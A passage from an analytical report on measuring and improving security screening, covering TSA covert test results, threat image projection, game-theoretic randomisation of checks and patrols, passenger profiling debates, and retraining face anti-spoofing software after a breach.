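| Procedure tests, October 2016 to March 2018 | TSA | About 15,600 tests, with local results too favourable | Detection rates |
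| Checkpoint tests, 2025 | DHS inspector general | Scanners couldn't screen shoes effectively (press reports) | The report |
| Face recognition and ID checks, 2026 | DHS inspector general | Six recommendations, of which TSA refused one | How many false IDs and wanted people got through |

With three catches in 70 tests, the true detection rate in 2015 was probably between 1% and 12%. John Roth, then inspector general, gave no rate when he testified to Congress that November. He said in *TSA* (Roth, 2015) that auditors with no special knowledge or training had tested eight airports of different sizes, with consistent results. Equipment, procedures and people had all failed, and the auditors found "layers of security simply missing". Trained attackers would presumably have done at least as well. At a hearing covered by Defense Daily in *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*,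 Roth said the results did not surprise TSA, whose own tests had shown much the same.

The fall from 96% getting through to around 80% may reflect progress, but nobody has published the number of tests in 2017 or whether the testers used the same methods. A different mix of items could produce a change of that size without any improvement at the checkpoints. Spending is also weak evidence of improvement. When Roth's office tested checked baggage screening in 2014, it found no improvement since 2009, despite more than $550 million of investment in between.

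The 2026 audit matters most for face recognition because its testers tried to find out whether TSA's face and document checks catch people with fraudulent IDs. An owner most wants to know that result, but it is secret. DHS has disclosed much more about how the technology performs on honest users. In 2023 and 2024 it tested the same type of checkpoint unit on more than 1,600 volunteers, and its published review rated the technology highly accurate, as reported in Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). A good score in that test means the unit takes usable pictures and matches people to their own IDs, but a unit can do both well and still accept a lookalike.

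### Who gets to see the results

Some secrecy is reasonable. A report that gives the item, the hiding place and the airport would save an attacker weeks of work, and even Roth, a severe critic of TSA, said the agency was justified in classifying its test results. But the people who have to fix a weakness need to be able to read about it, which they couldn't do in 2025.

That August, a finding from covert tests led inspectors to send the head of the department an urgent notice called a Seven-Day Letter, according to Capitol Releases. It reportedly concerned a new policy that let passengers keep their shoes on. DHS classified a key finding as top secret and limited access to 13 named people. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the 13 included three members of Congress and seven DHS employees, but nobody from TSA's leadership. The final report came out on 1 November 2025. In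 March 2026 the inspector general was still waiting for TSA to say whether it agreed.

DHS and TSA dispute this account. IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* reports that both agencies say they have taken all the recommended steps and cite more than 1,000 red-team tests (covert tests by people playing the enemy) as evidence that the policy is safe. But the number of tests doesn't show how much the checkpoints caught.

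A weakness may remain unfixed even when the right people can read the finding. Between 2015 and September 2018, TSA's Inspection office submitted nine weaknesses to the agency's process for fixing them. GAO found that the process had formally resolved none of them, and that TSA had taken up to seven months to choose an office to take charge.

GAO's audit is a good model for what to publish. The public version omits the detection rates, which are in the classified version, but explains who ran the tests, how many they ran, why some results were unreliable and how many weaknesses remained open. An attacker learns little from that, while a legislator can tell whether the agency is testing itself honestly. An owner could also publish a single detection rate for all methods and sites together, after a year's delay. The risk that a very bad rate would encourage people to try to get past the screening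 is a fair reason to delay publication until the worst weaknesses are fixed, but a poor reason to withhold the rate from the inspectors and engineers.

### Artificial threats on the X-ray screen

Threat image projection measures how well each X-ray operator detects threats, which covert tests are too slow and expensive to do. It inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. The operator either flags the bag or lets it go, and the system then reveals that the threat was artificial and records the operator's decision. The hit rate is the share of artificial threats that the operator catches. Many countries require projection, and at many European airports an operator whose hit rate is too low has to retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

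It also helps to keep operators alert. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among overlapping objects in pictures resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), people who almost never find a threat become readier to decide that nothing is there. This shift, rather than worse eyesight, explains the volunteers' misses. It works like a higher threshold in software. Under the bell-curve assumption used for the example checkpoint, an operator who catches 89% of threats while stopping 10% of harmless bags would catch only about 67% if greater reluctance to stop bags cut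 those unnecessary stops to 2%. A manager would see shorter queues and fewer pointless searches. Projection counters the shift by making threats appear more often and by alerting operators immediately when they have missed one.

Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 operators at a European airport to rate how realistic 600 pictures from 14 of its machines were. Operators there had a hit rate of 88%. After correcting for the extra misses included in the sample, the researchers found that 34% of the pictures had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene. For example, a threat might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide it. Such problems affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those projected onto bags.

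Riz à Porta and colleagues still think projection serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the pictures looked realistic. But flaws in the other pictures could inflate the hit rate. If operators caught 98% of the unrealistic pictures, an overall rate of 88% would mean they caught only about 83% of the realistic ones. Operators might also learn to look for flaws instead of weapons.

A hit rate of 88% also doesn't measure how well the whole checkpoint detects threats. The computer inserts the threat after the scan, so the test doesn't cover items the scanner can't image, items under a coat, or officers who open the right bag but don't find the knife. The American covert tests, in which testers got through 67 times out of 70, covered all of these. The two figures come from different countries and years, but they show how much the measures can differ.

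Artificial threats can lag behind real ones because they come from a library of pictures made earlier. At the airport in the study, each stored threat in the sample had appeared an average of about 376 times in a year. Operators may come to recognize the stored pictures, which raises the hit rate even if they are no better at spotting new threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues studied whether the pictures looked real, which is a separate question from whether the weapons were up to date.

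An airport could measure the lag by adding new items every few months and reporting the hit rate on each item's first appearances separately. Suppose operators catch 90% of familiar items and 65% of new ones, and new ones make up 8% of projections. The overall hit rate is still 88%, so nobody would notice the problem from that figure alone. Seized weapons and items that got past covert testers are good sources of new pictures, but both arrive after somebody has thought of the method, so the library will always be somewhat out of date against an adversary who invents new methods.

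Measuring detection also depends on collecting the data. According to HSToday, GAO found that TSA's records of operators' results were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because some machines couldn't upload them automatically. GAO later noted that TSA issued new procedures in October 2016 and began sending its regions monthly lists of airports with missing data. If the airports that fail to report are also the badly run ones, the national average will be too high.

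The same idea would work for people who compare faces. A bank can slip known fakes into the cases its staff review, and a border agency can occasionally show an officer a test pair of photos between travellers. This would measure the officer's attention and judgement, but not the camera or the software.

### Other signs of missed attacks

An owner already has data that might reveal a change, most of it ambiguous.

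Comparison scores are the easiest signal to monitor. Lookalikes and morphs should tend to score just above the threshold, so a growing cluster there may indicate attacks, but a new camera, a software update or summer tans can produce the same cluster. Rare attackers won't visibly change the distribution. At the example checkpoint, with one attacker among 500,000 travellers, even the lowest-scoring 0.1% of accepted travellers would include about 500 honest people for each attacker. Score distributions are much better at detecting equipment faults, such as a dirty lens. They become useful for detecting attackers where attacks are more common, such as at an online service where one customer in a hundred is fraudulent.

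Repeated failures are more informative, especially when a success follows. If the same phone is rejected five times and then accepted, the person using it may be an honest customer who found better light or an attacker who found a working method. Investigating a sample of these cases can uncover attacks that the system missed. This only works if the system's owner can link the attempts, which is hard when an attacker changes phones and accounts.

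A rise in capture failures can hide evasion, because faces that aren't captured never enter the match statistics. Comparing the number of faces captured with an independent count, such as one from a turnstile or a passenger list, shows how many people the system missed. Some of these misses will be due to rain and umbrellas rather than evasion.

Intelligence can warn of a method before anyone tries it at a checkpoint. Roth's examples are the 2006 plot to blow up transatlantic flights with liquid explosives and the bombs hidden in printer cartridges in 2010. He also listed failures, including the attacks of September 2001. Intelligence agencies hadn't known of 17 of the 19 hijackers, some of whom were recruited because they were unknown. A lack of warnings is therefore weak evidence that nobody is getting through.

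Owners can also use new information to look for past misses. Roth's office had a counter-terrorism centre compare more than 900,000 airport workers with its full database, and found 73 with active credentials and a terrorism-related code against their names. TSA's vetting had missed them because it didn't receive all the codes. A code isn't proof of guilt, but the comparison revealed a gap in the vetting that the ordinary records could not have shown. Getting permission took 18 months. A passport office could similarly run each new morph detector on the photos it already holds, where the law allows.

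Discoveries like these come late, which makes recent months look better than they were. If misses typically take a year to be discovered, last month will appear to have had almost none. A fair comparison counts the misses known after the same delay for each period, such as six months after each quarter ended.

The most direct way to measure detection is to thoroughly recheck a random sample of people who raised no alarm. At the online service described earlier, with 1% attackers and a 5% missed-attack rate, about one accepted customer in 2,000 is an attacker, so rechecking 10,000 would find around five. At the border checkpoint, it would take about ten million rechecks to find one, so airports need covert tests.

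### What field trials publish

In spring 2026, DHS tested cameras for photographing pedestrians leaving the United States by the Progreso bridge in Texas. Edwards (2026), in *DHS Tests Facial Biometrics for Pedestrian Border Exit*, reports that DHS invited six companies to demonstrate their equipment, chose three systems and built a replica of the crossing to test them in before moving to the bridge. There the cameras had to photograph people at walking pace, in darkness, and with sunglasses, hats and umbrellas.

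The published results are mostly praise. A supplier reported high-quality pictures of thousands of pedestrians a day, and an official of Customs and Border Protection (CBP) said that image capture had "exceeded expectations". Edwards doesn't report what share of pedestrians the cameras captured, what share matched their records, or how many matches were false, and mentions no test with impostors or people trying to hide. Thousands of good pictures a day could cover nearly everyone on the bridge or only half of them. US citizens could opt out, so a proper capture rate would have to count them separately.

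CBP called the process 97% accurate at two California crossings, San Ysidro and Otay Mesa, according to Biometric Update. If that is the share of honest travellers whom the software matched, the other 3% are left for an officer to check, and the figure doesn't measure how many impostors were caught. If it is the share of all decisions that were right, it is even less informative, because with one impostor in 500,000 travellers, a gate that let everybody through would be 99.9998% accurate.

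British police publish more about their watchlist cameras. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, leading to 962 arrests and ten false alerts. That very low rate, about one false alert for every 300,000 faces, is useful for judging the burden on innocent passers-by.

Nobody knows how many wanted people walked past without an alert. If the software recognised suspects as often as it did the volunteers in the 2022 police trial (89%), about one got past for every eight it recognised. If disguises and badly placed cameras cut the rate to 50%, one got past for every one it recognised, and the police would have published the same figures. Putting a few volunteers on the watchlist at each deployment would show which rate is closer to the truth.

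## Randomising checks when attackers choose among them

Covert tests often show that a check catches some methods well and others badly. Few operators can put everyone through every check, so they must choose who gets which. Attackers who can predict which check they will face will use a method it is likely to miss. Operators can prevent this prediction by choosing the check at random, and game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, can show how often to use each one.

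Researchers call this problem a security game. The defender moves first by committing to a policy, such as using check A on 60% of people. The attacker observes the policy and picks the best reply to it. The attacker may know the percentages, but not which check the next person will get.

### Two checks and two methods

Suppose each person gets one of two checks, and attackers have two methods.

| | Chance of catching method 1 | Chance of catching method 2 |
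|---|---|---|
| Check A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Check B | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the operator always uses check A, attackers will use method 2 and the system will catch 30% of them. If the operator always uses check B, attackers will use method 1 and the system will catch 20% of them.

Now suppose the operator uses A with probability p and B the rest of the time. The chance of catching each method is

method 1: 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

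method 2: 0.3p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.5p.

Using A more often makes method 1 riskier for attackers and method 2 safer. They will choose whichever is safer, so the operator wants the lower of the two chances to be as high as possible. That happens where they are equal:

0.2 + 0.7p = 0.8 − 0.5p, so p = 0.5.

An even mix of the two checks catches 55% of attackers, whichever method they use. No other policy can guarantee more, because an attacker who chooses method 1 with probability 5/12 has a 55% chance of being caught whichever check is used.

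The operator could publish the percentages without losing anything, but has to keep each draw secret until the person can no longer react. If attackers could see which check they would get before choosing their method, the even mix would catch 30% of them half the time and 20% the other half, an average of 25%, which is worse than always using A. A checkpoint where people can see two kinds of lane and choose between them has this weakness.

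### Profiling and the Carnival Booth argument

An operator can also use a profile to pick out the people who seem most dangerous. In the late 1990s, US airlines began using the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which scored passengers on their history of ticket purchases. It selected the highest scorers for extra checks, along with a few people at random. The government kept the profile secret.

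Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, argued that secrecy wouldn't protect the system, because passengers could tell when staff had singled them out. A terrorist group could send members on ordinary flights with nothing to hide, find out which of them the profile ignored, and use one of those for the attack. The real detection rates were secret, so Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that an extra search catches 75% of armed attackers, that the basic check catches 25%, and that staff can search 8% of passengers. If they choose the 8% at random, the system catches

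0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 29%.

If the profile chooses 6% and chance chooses 2%, a member whom the profile always ignores faces only the random searches, and the system catches

0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98 = 26%.

In their simulations, four trips without an extra search were enough to make the profile worse than random selection, and after six it was useless. This was true even of profiles that separated terrorists from other passengers very well.

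Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that the argument depends on several assumptions. The group must have many members to try. The profile must rate them independently, which implies that intelligence agencies can't connect them. Each member's rating must stay the same between the trial trip and the attack, and the group must be willing to attack no matter what it learns.

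Their counterexample is a lone attacker whom the profile selects with 60% probability. The basic check catches 20% of attackers and the extra search catches 85%. He will attack only if he thinks he has at least a 25% chance of success. Without a trial trip, his chance is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80% = 41%, so he attacks. If he makes a trial trip, there is a 60% chance that he learns the profile selects him and gives up. Otherwise he attacks with an 80% chance of success, so his overall chance falls to 0.4 × 80% = 32%.

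That result assumes he acts alone. If the same profile rates two members independently, the chance that it ignores at least one is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. Trial trips then raise the group's chance of success to 51%, or to 63% with three members. If the profile always gives the members the same rating because it links them, the chance stays at 32%. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how well the authorities can connect members of a group, which neither paper could measure.

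Profiling may also gain more against attackers who haven't probed the system than it loses against those who have. Under Chakrabarti and Strauss's assumptions, its catch rate against a group that has probed thoroughly is three percentage points lower than random selection's. If a profile would select half of all terrorists, as Martonosi and Barnett roughly guess, the same system would catch 51% of attackers who hadn't probed, 22 points more than random selection. Random selection would then catch more attackers overall only if nearly nine in ten came from groups that had probed. But groups that prepare this carefully may also be the most dangerous, so the number of attackers caught isn't the only thing that matters.

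Both papers support improving the basic check that everybody gets. Raising its detection rate from 25% to 40% would raise the overall detection rate of Chakrabarti and Strauss's random system from 29% to 43%, a much larger change than the three points in dispute. In Martonosi and Barnett's main example, a five-point improvement in the basic check (which is also part of the extra search) stops five more attackers in a hundred. The same improvement stops 2.5 more if made to the rest of the extra search, and 1.5 more if made to the profile's accuracy. Selecting the right person achieves little if the search can't find the weapon. Several of the hijackers of September 2001 received extra scrutiny, but staff stopped none of them and weren't searching for box cutters at the time.

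Watchlist cameras have the same weakness as a profile, because the banned group described earlier can send members past them to find out whom they miss. A guard who compares randomly chosen visitors with the watchlist adds a risk of being caught that trial visits can't remove, though it may be small. If the guard checks 5% of visitors and recognises 60% of the banned people among them, a member whom the cameras always miss still has a 97% chance of getting in.

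### Games for a whole airport

The two-check example ignores queues and treats all passengers alike. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016) accounted for queues and differences between passengers in a model they called a threat screening game. They developed it with TSA, which was planning to tailor each passenger's screening to their risk level and flight.

The game divides the day into time windows and passengers into categories, such as high-risk passengers on a particular flight. Each machine can screen a limited number of people per window, and some passengers go through a combination of machines. The attacker chooses a time, a flight and a weapon, but can't choose the risk level that TSA assigns. The operator looks for the random allocation that minimises the expected harm from the attacker's best choice.

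Limited capacity can lower the guarantee considerably. If check B in the earlier example can handle only 30% of people, the operator has to use A for the other 70%. The system then catches 69% of attackers who use method 1 but only 45% of those who use method 2, so the guarantee falls from 55% to 45%. If B can handle only 10% of people in the morning rush, the guarantee for that period is 35%, and an attacker who knows this will come then, even if the average over the day is good.

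The best allocation is also hard to compute, because the number of ways to assign passengers to machines grows enormously with the number of categories. The ideal solution may send an average of 2.8 passengers in a category to a certain scanner. Staff can produce that average by switching between plans that send two and plans that send three, but some sets of averages can't be produced by any mix of plans that stays within every machine's capacity. Brown and colleagues' algorithm searches for a good set that can. In randomly generated games, it protected flights better when it could use both risk level and flight than when it used risk level alone. The harms in those games were random numbers, so the result doesn't measure any airport's security.

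In *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Shah, Sinha and colleagues criticised early versions for assuming that the operator knows how many passengers will arrive each hour and can screen them all within that hour. Real passengers arrive in bursts before flights. Shah and colleagues' software instead decides what to do with each passenger on arrival, based on the current queues, and never exceeds a chosen level of risk. In simulations, it cut the average delay by 25% with no increase in risk.

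There is little sign that airports have used these games to screen passengers. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020), a review by several of the games' developers, describes security games used to choose patrols for airport police, air marshals and the US Coast Guard. For threat screening games, it reports only tests "with real-world airport data".

### Tests of randomised patrols

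Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a security game in 2007 to choose road checkpoints and routes for dog patrols. Perrault and colleagues report that seizures of guns and drugs rose significantly afterwards and that the police kept the system for ten years. There was no comparison airport, so the rise could have had other causes. TSA's air marshals cost about $800 million in 2015. TSA evaluated their scheduling system and found it useful, but GAO later found that the agency had no data on how well the marshals or its other aviation security measures deter attacks.

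Fare dodging is common enough to allow a comparison of patrol schedules. In *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues tested two kinds of schedule on the Los Angeles Blue Line over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Two officers checked tickets for up to two hours a day. On 11 days they followed a schedule calculated from a security game, and on the other ten they followed one that chose among possible moves with equal probability. Nobody told them which kind they had. A phone app gave them a new schedule if an interruption, such as writing a citation, made them miss a train. They could also leave a schedule that seemed unproductive, and they did so on eight of the ten equal-probability days but on none of the security-game days.

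| Average per 30 minutes | Game-based schedule | Equal-probability schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Warnings, citations and arrests | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Share of those checked who were caught | 16.0% | 15.7% |

Officers caught over 60% more people with the game-based schedule, a statistically significant difference. But the last row, calculated from the other two, shows that they were hardly any better at picking out fare dodgers. Nearly all of the gain came from sending them to busier trains and stations, where they could check more passengers. That is useful to a transit agency, but it isn't evidence that the schedule was harder for fare dodgers to evade.

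The experiment also couldn't show whether randomness helps, because both schedules were random. Delle Fave and colleagues accept that posting officers at the busiest places might have done as well in the short run. They expect riders to learn and avoid a fixed pattern, but 21 days was too short for riders to learn either schedule. They suggest testing the idea in a controlled trial lasting about a year.

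A counter-terrorism exercise on the same transit system provides weaker evidence. *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) reports that 80 officers patrolled ten stations for a day, first on schedules made by people and then on game-based ones. Observers rated security higher under the game-based schedules on 11 of 12 questions. Nobody played an attacker, and the officers may have improved with practice. Kraus, who worked on the fare experiment, considered the Los Angeles transit system the only security game that anyone had truly evaluated in the field (*Human-Agent Decision-making*, 2016).

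### When the table is wrong

Real attackers rarely know the exact mix. Someone who watches ten people go through an even mix of A and B has about a one in three chance of seeing the same check at least seven times, and might conclude that it is the usual one. With the even mix, this mistake doesn't change the attacker's risk, because both methods carry the same risk. *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) models attackers who have seen only part of the defence and adapt to their own successes and failures. Kraus reports that allowing for such imperfect reasoning helped defenders in laboratory games, even when security experts played the attackers.

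However, an operator who exploits attackers' habits takes a risk. The last column of this table assumes that 80% of attackers use method 1 out of habit.

| People who get check A | Guaranteed detection | Detection while the habit lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 70% | 45% | 64% |
| 100% | 30% | 78% |

Always using check A gives the best recorded results until attackers notice and adapt. An operator who tests often enough to detect that change quickly might reasonably use A 70% of the time, while one who tests once a year should stay near 50%.

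The harm from each method is harder to estimate than the detection rates. If a successful attack by method 1 does twice as much damage as one by method 2, the operator should use A for about 74% of people, which catches 72% of attackers who use method 1 and 43% of those who use method 2. If that estimate is wrong and the methods are equally harmful, attackers can switch to method 2, and the system will catch 43% of them instead of 55%. Attackers may also value the outcomes differently from the operator. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) examines cases where the best mix can depend on whether attackers can observe it, something the operator may not know.

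Moderate errors in the detection rates matter less. B's 80% against method 2 might come from 40 catches in 50 covert tests, and the true rate could then be as low as 66%. At that rate, the even mix would still catch 48% of attackers who used method 2. A method missing from the table is a much bigger problem. If both checks catch a third method only 10% of the time, every mix of them will catch only 10% of the attackers who use it. The operator then needs a better check. Covert testers who choose their own methods are more likely to find such a gap than any calculation is.

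### Making random selection work

For *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues*, Kantor and Roberts (2025) surveyed and interviewed security directors at places such as stadiums. Most survey respondents considered extra checks on randomly chosen bags important and feasible, but only 17% had ever used them. Some directors feared having to defend a random method after an attacker got through, and others doubted that their staff could carry it out.

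Procedures that venues call random often aren't. Many check people at a fixed interval, such as every tenth person, which an observer can work out by counting. One director said selecting people this way had led to "unintentional profiling". Another described a supervisor who was supposed to pick lanes at random but usually took them in turn. A machine that makes the choice and records it avoids both problems, and the record would help a director defend the method later. Assigning staff to lanes at random also makes it harder for a corrupt officer to let an accomplice through.

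Independent random draws leave some people unchecked for years. Kantor and Roberts describe a federal recommendation to recheck the backgrounds of a random tenth of employees each year. The agency thought this would cover everyone in ten years, but 0.9 to the power of ten is about 0.35, so roughly a third would still not have been rechecked. An employer could instead divide the staff into ten random groups and check one a year. Employees who had just been checked would then know they would not be rechecked for years, unless the employer also rechecked a few people at random.

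Random selection can protect people from prejudice and make checks unpredictable. The White House commission that recommended passenger profiling in 1997 also wanted some random selection, so that no group would be singled out. Chakrabarti and Strauss argued that CAPS violated the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. Their legal argument relies partly on their finding that profiling is less effective than random search, so the argument is weaker where the assumptions behind that finding fail.

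Giving everyone the same chance of selection at each crossing still burdens frequent travellers more. A commuter who crosses a border 450 times a year, with a 5% chance of selection each time, can expect about 22 extra checks, while someone who crosses twice will probably have none. If the extra check is a face comparison that gives more false alarms for one ethnic group, members of that group will also face more questioning, even when everyone is equally likely to be selected. The operator could limit how often the same person is selected, but anyone who had reached the limit would know that they wouldn't be selected at the next crossing.

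## Deciding when and how to change the system

Random selection gives little protection against a method that every check misses. When a covert tester, a fraud investigator or an alert officer finds such a method, the system's owner must decide how fast to act and what to change, usually without knowing how many people have already used it.

### From discovery to release

The system's owner should first confirm that the attack works. Staff need to save the pictures, scores and settings from the incident before the system overwrites them, then repeat the attack with a fresh copy of the artefact on the same software version. They also need to find out which step failed, because retraining presentation attack detection (PAD) won't help if PAD flagged the mask and an officer let the wearer through. They can measure the success rate more precisely later. Three successes in five tries are consistent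 with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%, but even 15% would be serious at an unattended gate.

The next step is to estimate who could use the method. A mask that takes a skilled team a month to fit to each wearer is a less urgent problem than one that anybody can order. Searching stored records, where the law allows it, may reveal earlier uses.

Containment, a temporary measure that limits the damage while engineers work on something better, comes before repair. For example, the newest airport cabin-bag scanners, of a standard called C3, let passengers leave liquids in their bags and carry containers larger than the old limit of 100 ml. In 2024, technical information validated by the laboratories of the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) showed that the approved versions needed to perform better. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2108* (2024)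 restored the 100 ml limit for these scanners from 1 September. The Commission asked manufacturers to revise their products and submit them for testing, and allowed the limit to end for each version that passed. *European airports reintroduce 100ml limit on liquids following issues with new scanners* (Conroy, 2024) attributes the restriction to a technical issue rather than "any new threat".

The limit took weeks to impose and far longer to remove. ACI EUROPE, the airports' trade association, said in *Europe’s airports issue stark warning, calling for urgent EU leadership and action* (2025) that Britain recertified the scanners of one manufacturer, Smiths Detection, in April 2025 and the EU followed in July, while airports with other makes still had no date. Corry (2026) reports in *Shannon airport allows containers up to two litres* that Shannon Airport in Ireland kept its limit until 7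 September 2026, by which time it had upgraded scanners installed in 2021. Some of that wait may reflect Shannon's own timetable, but an owner should still choose a containment measure that staff could keep up for a year or two, and set a date for reviewing it.

Once a repair has passed a retest by attackers who can adapt, the owner can release it at a few gates first. The other gates can run the new version in the background, where it scores the same pictures as the current version without affecting anyone, so the owner can see how many more honest people it would stop. After full release, covert testers should try the original attack again, and repeat it after later updates, because any of them could undo the repair.

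### Six possible repairs

The entries in this table are judgements about a typical face gate.

| Repair | Speed | Main cost | What it stops | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter PAD threshold | Minutes | More honest people stopped | Attacks that only just passed | Overloaded officers |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | Examples and a full retest | The new attack and similar ones | Worse detection of old attacks |
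| Another sensor | Months to years | Equipment and maintenance | Artefacts that look right but have the wrong depth or material | Attackers move to gates without the sensor |
| Human check | Hours to days | Wages and queues | Artefacts that look odd close up | Fatigue, bribery, lookalikes |
| Changed procedure | Days to weeks | Slower screening | Every method that needs the forbidden item or action | The new rule hints at the weakness |
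| Withdrawal | Minutes | Manual screening of everyone | All attacks on the software | Loss of everything the software was catching |

A system can cost much more than its purchase price suggests. C3 scanners cost eight times as much as the X-ray machines they replace and four times as much to maintain, according to ACI EUROPE's *Changes to EU regulation restrict the use of new generation baggage scanners* (2024). The association also expected the restored limit to slow checkpoints and require extra staff, which would add to the costs of airports that had already bought the scanners.

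Withdrawing a gate after a breach often lets more attackers through than leaving it on. Suppose a gate catches 95% of ordinary attackers and 40% of those using a new mask, while officers working alone would catch 70% of both. Switching the gate off helps only if more than about 45% of attackers use the mask. That share may be small on the day of discovery and close to 100% once the method is public, so the right decision can change within a week. If the owner always withdraws a gate after a breach, attackers can also breach it in order to get it switched off.

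### What a stricter threshold costs

Raising the PAD false-alarm rate from 1% to 3% adds 1,000 false alarms a day at the example checkpoint, which handles 50,000 travellers a day. If an officer needs three minutes for each (an assumed figure), the extra alarms take 50 hours of staff time a day, or the full shifts of six or seven people.

Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the missed-attack rate would fall from 5% to about 1.8%. Since only one attacker comes every ten days, PAD would flag one more attacker about every 315 days. Each extra detection would cost about $630,000 in wages at $40 an hour.

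| Case | Missed at 1% false alarms | Missed at 3% | Extra false alarms per extra attacker flagged | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint, usual attacks | 5% | 1.8% | 315,000 | 16,000 |
| Checkpoint, every attacker using a new mask | 60% | 42% | 57,000 | 2,800 |
| Online sign-up, 1% of customers attackers | 5% | 1.8% | 62 | 3 |

The stricter threshold is well worth the extra false alarms for the online service. At the checkpoint, it stops more additional attacks per extra false alarm against the new mask than against the usual attacks, but it still misses 42% of attacks with the new mask, so it can only contain the problem temporarily.

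Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that officers recognise every attacker PAD flags. Suppose they currently recognise 60%. If tripling the number of alarms made them slightly more careless and lowered that to 58%, the checkpoint would stop no more attackers than before. The owner should also consider other uses for the 50 hours a day, since six officers might catch more masks by watching the gates than by clearing false alarms.

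### Teaching the software a new attack

Retraining the software on one captured mask isn't enough, because it may learn that mask's paint or the lighting in the evidence room. The owner needs copies of the mask from several makers, worn by several people and photographed by the cameras in service, along with genuine faces photographed in the same conditions. The nylon-mask pictures that Manasa and colleagues collected wouldn't be enough on their own, because they all came from one model of phone.

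Training on more varied data greatly reduces errors. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* reports an average error (the mean of the missed-attack and false-alarm rates) of 11.36% on unfamiliar datasets after training on one dataset, and 3.74% after training on three. Adding another large collection cut the error to 2.35%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used labelled pictures from each unfamiliar dataset to choose the final version of the model.

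Pictures from service can supply genuine faces for training, but the system will have labelled any attack it missed as genuine. At the online service, about one accepted customer in 2,000 is an attacker, and the proportion will be higher if a new attack method is spreading. Training on the mislabelled pictures would teach the software to accept the attacks it missed, so people should check a sample of the labels first.

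The number of examples needed depends on how new the attack really is. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing*, hypothesize that many new attacks combine familiar clues. A silicone mask may have a stiff shape, odd reflections and altered skin texture, each of which also occurs in other attacks. If so, software that already detects these clues separately may need few or no examples of the combination. The tests on omitted attack types in *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation* partly support this. The error was 0.19% for seven of the 14 types, including silicone masks, but 9.22% for replayed images and 12.49% for attacks meant to hide the person's identity. An owner should test the current version on the new attack before paying to collect many examples.

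### Why software forgets

A neural network stores what it has learned in one large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts to reduce error on the training examples. If all the attack examples are nylon masks, training can ruin the network's ability to detect printed photos, because nothing in the calculation discourages that change. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

In *Steering Vision-Language Pre-trained Models for Incremental Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on printed photos from one public dataset and then on replayed videos from another.

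| Training | Error on the old attack | Error on the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both datasets together | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| New dataset only, no protection | 14.18% | 0.13% |
| SD-LoRA, a general method for learning in stages | 16.42% | 0.00% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 0.84% | 0.17% |

A supplier who tested only the new attack would have chosen SD-LoRA, which performed worst of the four on the old one. But the damage varies. Unprotected retraining raised the error on the old attack only to 3.67% when the printed photos came from the second dataset and the replayed videos from the first. The cameras changed along with the attacks, so the change of cameras may have caused some of the forgetting. Li and colleagues also used a single random seed, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with other seeds.

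Their method builds on a technique that adds a penalty to the training error:

error on new examples + ½ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value after the earlier training, and Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old skill depends on it. Training penalizes changes to important weights heavily, while the rest can change freely. Li and colleagues protect only the half of the weights that mattered most for each earlier dataset, and give each dataset some small components of its own. This protection made their detector less accurate on new data. After training on four datasets in a row, it had an error of 2.59% on the newest, compared with 0% for unprotected retraining.

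Deepfake detectors, which matter for injection attacks, also get worse at detecting earlier kinds of forgery when they are trained on new ones. *DevFD* (2025) reports that one method designed to prevent this lost 40.72% of its performance on earlier kinds while learning a new one.

The simplest remedy is to train on old and new examples together, if the owner still has the old ones. Li and colleagues point out that privacy law typically prevents companies from keeping or reusing customers' face data without explicit consent and strict safeguards. This is less of an obstacle when paid testers perform the attacks. An owner who asks testers and volunteers at the start for consent to long-term reuse may never need a method for learning without old data.

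### Systems that update stored faces

Some systems replace or adjust a person's stored template after a successful match, so that it keeps up with ageing, glasses or a new beard. But a false match changes the template too, which makes the next false match easier.

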